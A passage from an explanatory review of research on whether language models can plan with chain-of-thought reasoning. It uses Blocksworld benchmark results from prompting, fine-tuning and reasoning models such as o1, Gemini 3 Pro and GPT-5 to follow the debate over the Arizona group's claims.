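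These language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers, so they can perform only a limited number of operations one after another before producing each word. Writing out steps eases this limit because the model can use its intermediate results in later steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a suitable transformer writing *T* steps can compute anything that a circuit of size *T* can.

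The number of steps has to grow with the problem. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that, under standard assumptions, transformers cannot solve some fairly basic problems if the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. One such problem is finding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. With no limit on steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

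So transformers can, in principle, carry out the bracket method on long expressions. But these theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the experimental evidence on length generalization as mixed.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, by Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), proves that a model with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking word positions loses the extra power of written steps if it must also learn to handle solutions longer than those in training. Letting the vocabulary grow with the problem restores that power. The two main difficulties are copying repeatedly and finding the most recent occurrence of an item. The bracket method involves both, since each round copies the expression and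 inserts the latest result. The theorem is about learning during training, so it applies only indirectly to examples in a prompt.

The size of the steps also matters. Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied six tasks, including Blocksworld, in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*. They found that written steps help by splitting a problem into easily learned parts, and that explicitly noting the important variables helps too. The coin examples used by Anil and colleagues do this by stating which way up the coin is after every flip, while those in *Chain of Thoughtlessness* count all the flips at the end. With a few short examples like Anil's and no further training, Google's LaMDA could write out correct solutions for 20 flips.

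A model that repeats a template as many times as the problem requires, and updates the coin's state correctly each time, is carrying out an algorithm for the coin task, even though Anil and colleagues call this ability "variable length template matching". Their term sounds like the pattern matching that Stechly and colleagues contrast with learning an algorithm.

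## Whether the limit lay in the prompts, the measure or the models

*Chain of Thoughtlessness* tested a handful of prompts on three models and counted a plan as correct only if all of it worked. Other researchers have since written different kinds of examples, given credit for partly correct plans and tested newer models. Newer models have made by far the biggest difference on large problems.

### Examples that show search and keep track of the blocks

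Ordinary worked examples run straight from the problem to the solution, whereas someone solving a puzzle often tries a move, hits a dead end and goes back. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, therefore wrote examples that include dead ends and backtracking. Their examples also restate the current arrangement along the way ("D on table, A on C on B on table"), so the model doesn't have to work it out again from all the earlier moves. They tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld and on Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages:

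| Examples in the prompt | Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worked steps | 35% | 14% |
| Search, guided by human intuition | 45% | 24% |
| Search, mostly random | 44% | 24% |
| Human-guided search, arrangement restated | 84% | 80% |
| Mostly random search, arrangement restated | 82% | 80% |

Most of the gain came from restating the arrangement. This supports the idea that models often fail because they lose track of where things are, even with a workable method.

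The random examples did as well as the human-guided ones and took less work to produce, which partly answers the 2024 complaint about human labour. To make the random examples, Sel and colleagues mixed steps from four failed attempts with steps from one successful attempt, and always ended with the moves that reach the goal. However, the Blocksworld example printed in their appendix starts by explaining which part of the goal to achieve first and which blocks have to come off. Someone who understands Blocksworld probably had to supply that strategy.

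Restating the arrangement can't be enough by itself, because the progression proof prompt also did that and helped little or not at all. The model also needs a way to choose moves.

Model size mattered too. The new examples raised the largest Llama 3.1 model's Blocksworld score from 25% to 77%, but the smallest model's only from 4% to 5%. Sel and colleagues suggest that the prompt activates "latent planning capabilities", but larger models may simply be better at learning from a prompt.

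These results don't answer the point about larger problems, because the Blocksworld problems were almost certainly small. Sel and colleagues followed the setup of an earlier study by the Arizona group. That study's standard test uses three to five blocks, and the examples Sel and colleagues print have four. They don't break down the scores by number of blocks. GPT-4's answers with ordinary worked examples averaged 67 tokens (words or pieces of words), far too few to list the 38 actions that a 20-block stack requires.

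They did run one test of longer solutions, using 200 Logistics problems on which Llama 3.1 70B wrote solutions at least 20 actions long. They checked whether the situation the model described matched the moves it had made. Restating the situation greatly reduced the errors, so the method would plausibly help with larger problems, but they did not report how often plans succeeded at each length.

### Giving credit for plans that break no rules

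The 2024 scoring gives a plan with 31 good actions and one bad one the same score as nonsense. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn argue in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) that this can hide progress. They also measured how many plans were executable, meaning that every action was allowed at its point in the plan, even if the plan didn't reach the goal.

They fine-tuned a model rather than prompting it. They trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on 4,000 problems from each of eight planning domains, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. On new problems of the same lengths, 99.3% of its plans were valid. On problems needing 17 to 32 actions, 34.8% were valid and 42.3% were executable. In Blocksworld, the share of valid plans fell from 98.5% to 13.5%.

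They then trained versions that wrote out intermediate steps. One version stated the conditions and effects of each action, and another repeated the goal and counted the remaining steps. For a fair comparison, all three versions in this table also had the sentences of their training problems shuffled:

| Training | Longer plans: valid | Longer plans: executable | New domains: valid | New domains: executable |
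|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intermediate steps | 35.0% | 48.3% | 0% | 75.5% |
| Conditions and effects | 29.5% | 43.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Goal and steps remaining | 12.1% | 18.7% | 5.5% | 53.4% |

According to the abstract, chain of thought makes plans more likely to be executable. In this comparison, it did so only in new domains, where the plans were of familiar length, and only in the version that spelled out conditions and effects. On longer plans, both kinds of intermediate steps lowered both scores, so chain of thought didn't help there even by the more forgiving measure.

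In the new domains, the version trained on conditions and effects wrote only legal plans, but none reached the goal. As with the progression proof prompt, being able to choose legal moves was not enough to find a plan that worked.

Huang and colleagues also gave their models the first 15 correct actions of each longer plan, so that the remainder was of a length familiar from training. The share of valid plans from the version trained to write both kinds of intermediate steps rose from 23.8% to 54.2%, moving it from last to first among the versions compared. Writing the steps seems to have helped as long as the remaining plan was no longer than those in training. This supports the 2024 paper's view that the benefit depends on similarity to the examples, though here the examples were training data.

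Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, was the only method that clearly improved validity on longer plans. Reinforcement learning on a tenth of the longer problems raised validity on the rest from 34.8% to 41.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems raised it to 37.7%.

A later study, *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that checking moves and finding a route to the goal are separate abilities. It gave open models with up to 27 billion weights 1,040 questions about planning problems. Models that were larger or reasoned for longer were better at judging whether an action was allowed and what it would change, but the improvement was much smaller for judging whether a situation could be reached at all. The study did not test whether models could write large Blocksworld plans, and the strongest models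 are much larger than those it tested.

### o1 and the disguised puzzle

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, within about a week of its release. Their paper, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* ("LRM" stands for "large reasoning model"), used PlanBench, a set of planning tests that their group had created in 2022.

The standard Blocksworld test in PlanBench has 600 problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. The group's Mystery Blocksworld disguises these problems with misleading names. A model that relies on familiar words about blocks should do badly on it, while a conventional planner is unaffected.

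| Test | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Same problems, misleading names | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Same problems, random strings as names | 0% | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6–20 blocks | – | 23.6% |

The o1-preview scores in the table came from prompts with no solved examples, so the prompts did not demonstrate a method. Adding one solved example lowered the Blocksworld scores of several of the older models. Claude 3 Opus fell from 59.3% to 48.1%, and GPT-4-Turbo from 40.1% to 23%.

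The larger test had 110 problems whose shortest solutions took 20 to 40 steps. o1-preview solved 26 of them, mostly those needing fewer than 28 steps. The researchers noticed that the model seemed to have a limit on how much reasoning it could write per problem, which they acknowledge may have lowered its scores. This possible limit makes the decline on longer problems weaker evidence about the model's method.

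Valmeekam and colleagues interpret the results as a change in kind, describing earlier language models as "approximate retrievers" and o1 as an "approximate reasoner". They guess that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 which reasoning steps are useful. They also stress that its gains were not robust. When they made 100 of the problems impossible to solve, o1-preview recognized only 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. A conventional planner solved all 600 standard problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

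### The charge of moving the goalposts

The November 2024 blog post *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* draws a very different conclusion from the same numbers. Its writer had seen language models' near-total failure on disguised Blocksworld as some of the best evidence that they could not reason generally. A jump from almost zero to 52.8% removed much of that evidence. In a footnote, the writer complains about "the level of goalpost-moving" in the o1 paper but does not say which standards had changed.

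The researchers had already offered a partial defence in the paper, writing that PlanBench was always meant to be an extensible set of tools and that the 600 small problems were only one part of it. Their earlier work supports them on problem size, since *Chain of Thoughtlessness* had used stacks of up to 20 blocks before o1 existed. They had also been recommending external checkers since early 2024, so their demand for guaranteed correctness was not new.

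The charge is stronger when applied to cost. The paper says that PlanBench did not originally measure efficiency, and justifies adding it on the grounds that reasoning models work longer on some problems than on others. That is a good reason to measure cost, but a high cost is not evidence that a model can't plan.

If the new name puts o1 in a separate class, its success doesn't contradict the claim that language models can't plan, partly by definition. In the blog post, o1 counts as a language model and its success as evidence against the claim. Whichever name we use, a model that writes its reasoning in text solved most of a test that the group had used for two years to show that such models couldn't.

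### Reasoning models on hundreds of blocks

Later reasoning models have gone far beyond the problems on which o1-preview failed. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 45 new Blocksworld problems with 5 to 477 blocks. In a version updated in 2026, they report how many each model solved in a single attempt without tools, and how many it solved when random strings replaced all the names:

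| Solver | Usual names (of 45) | Random names (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 29 | 29 |

Two Gemini models beat the best conventional planner, which had 30 minutes per problem. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with random names. Familiarity may still help, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognizes Blocksworld from its structure even when the names are disguised. But in four other domains that it never recognized in disguise, it solved only seven fewer problems with the names disguised, 134 instead of 141.

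Corrêa and colleagues don't report scores by number of blocks, so it's unclear whether any model solved the largest problem in their test, which had 477 blocks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, is clearer about size. In its broadest test, Gemini 3 Pro was given 33 problems, the smallest with 50 blocks in six towers. Each problem required it to dig out between 2 and 21 blocks and stack them in a given order.

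Gemini 3 Pro solved 16 of the 33, always with the shortest possible plan. It solved all 15 problems that needed 422 steps or fewer, but only one of the 18 that needed more than 500. The largest of the 15 had at least 1,196 blocks, in 46 towers of 26 or more. Most of those blocks were irrelevant to the goal, so the number of steps is a better guide to difficulty than the number of blocks. The longest solution in the o1-preview test was about a tenth of 422 steps.

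Another test required a stack made of one block from each tower. The model succeeded on 14 of 43 problems, but one success was a stack of 104 blocks that took 766 steps. The DeepMind prompt contained a single example, which had four blocks and a six-step plan but no reasoning.

Models still fail once problems grow large enough, but that size is now much larger. The remaining failures also don't establish that a model lacks a procedure for problems of that size, because it can fail a problem in one wording and solve it in another. The DeepMind researchers rewrote the 33 problems as puzzles about a network of nodes and links, with no mention of blocks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 14 of these, including six that it had failed in their original form, the longest of which needed 1,284 steps. It also failed eight that it had solved as Blocksworld.

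The amount of reasoning supports the same conclusion. On problems it solved, the model wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan, whether the plan was short or long. The researchers take this as strong evidence that it carries out an algorithm one step at a time. However, they saw only summaries of the reasoning, and they concede in a footnote that they can't rule out "repetitive pattern application". The dispute over whether repeating a template counts as following an algorithm therefore continues with newer models than the ones that started it.

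### What the Arizona group kept

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, their fuller study of o1, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) stand by the conclusion of *Chain of Thoughtlessness* about standard chain-of-thought prompts, but exempt o1 because they think its training gave it something closer to deliberate reasoning. o1 solved 94% of their Logistics problems, and 52% when they disguised the problems with random names.

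The researchers still don't trust o1's answers without a check. In one case, o1 wrote that block A was "on" block C because A was on B and B was on C, but the puzzle's rules define "on" as directly on top. They recommend the same external checkers for reasoning models as for older ones. A 2025 journal version of the study, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, extends the evaluation to DeepSeek-R1.

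The newer results largely do not test the claim about prompts in "Chain of Thoughtlessness?". Corrêa and colleagues gave the models example plans from two other puzzles, and the DeepMind prompt had one Blocksworld plan. Neither prompt showed the reasoning behind its plans, so neither study can show whether worked examples now teach models a procedure.

These results show that the best models no longer need a prompt to give them a method for solving Blocksworld problems. Corrêa and colleagues found that the model often uses the method demonstrated in the universal algorithm prompt, although their own prompt does not include it.
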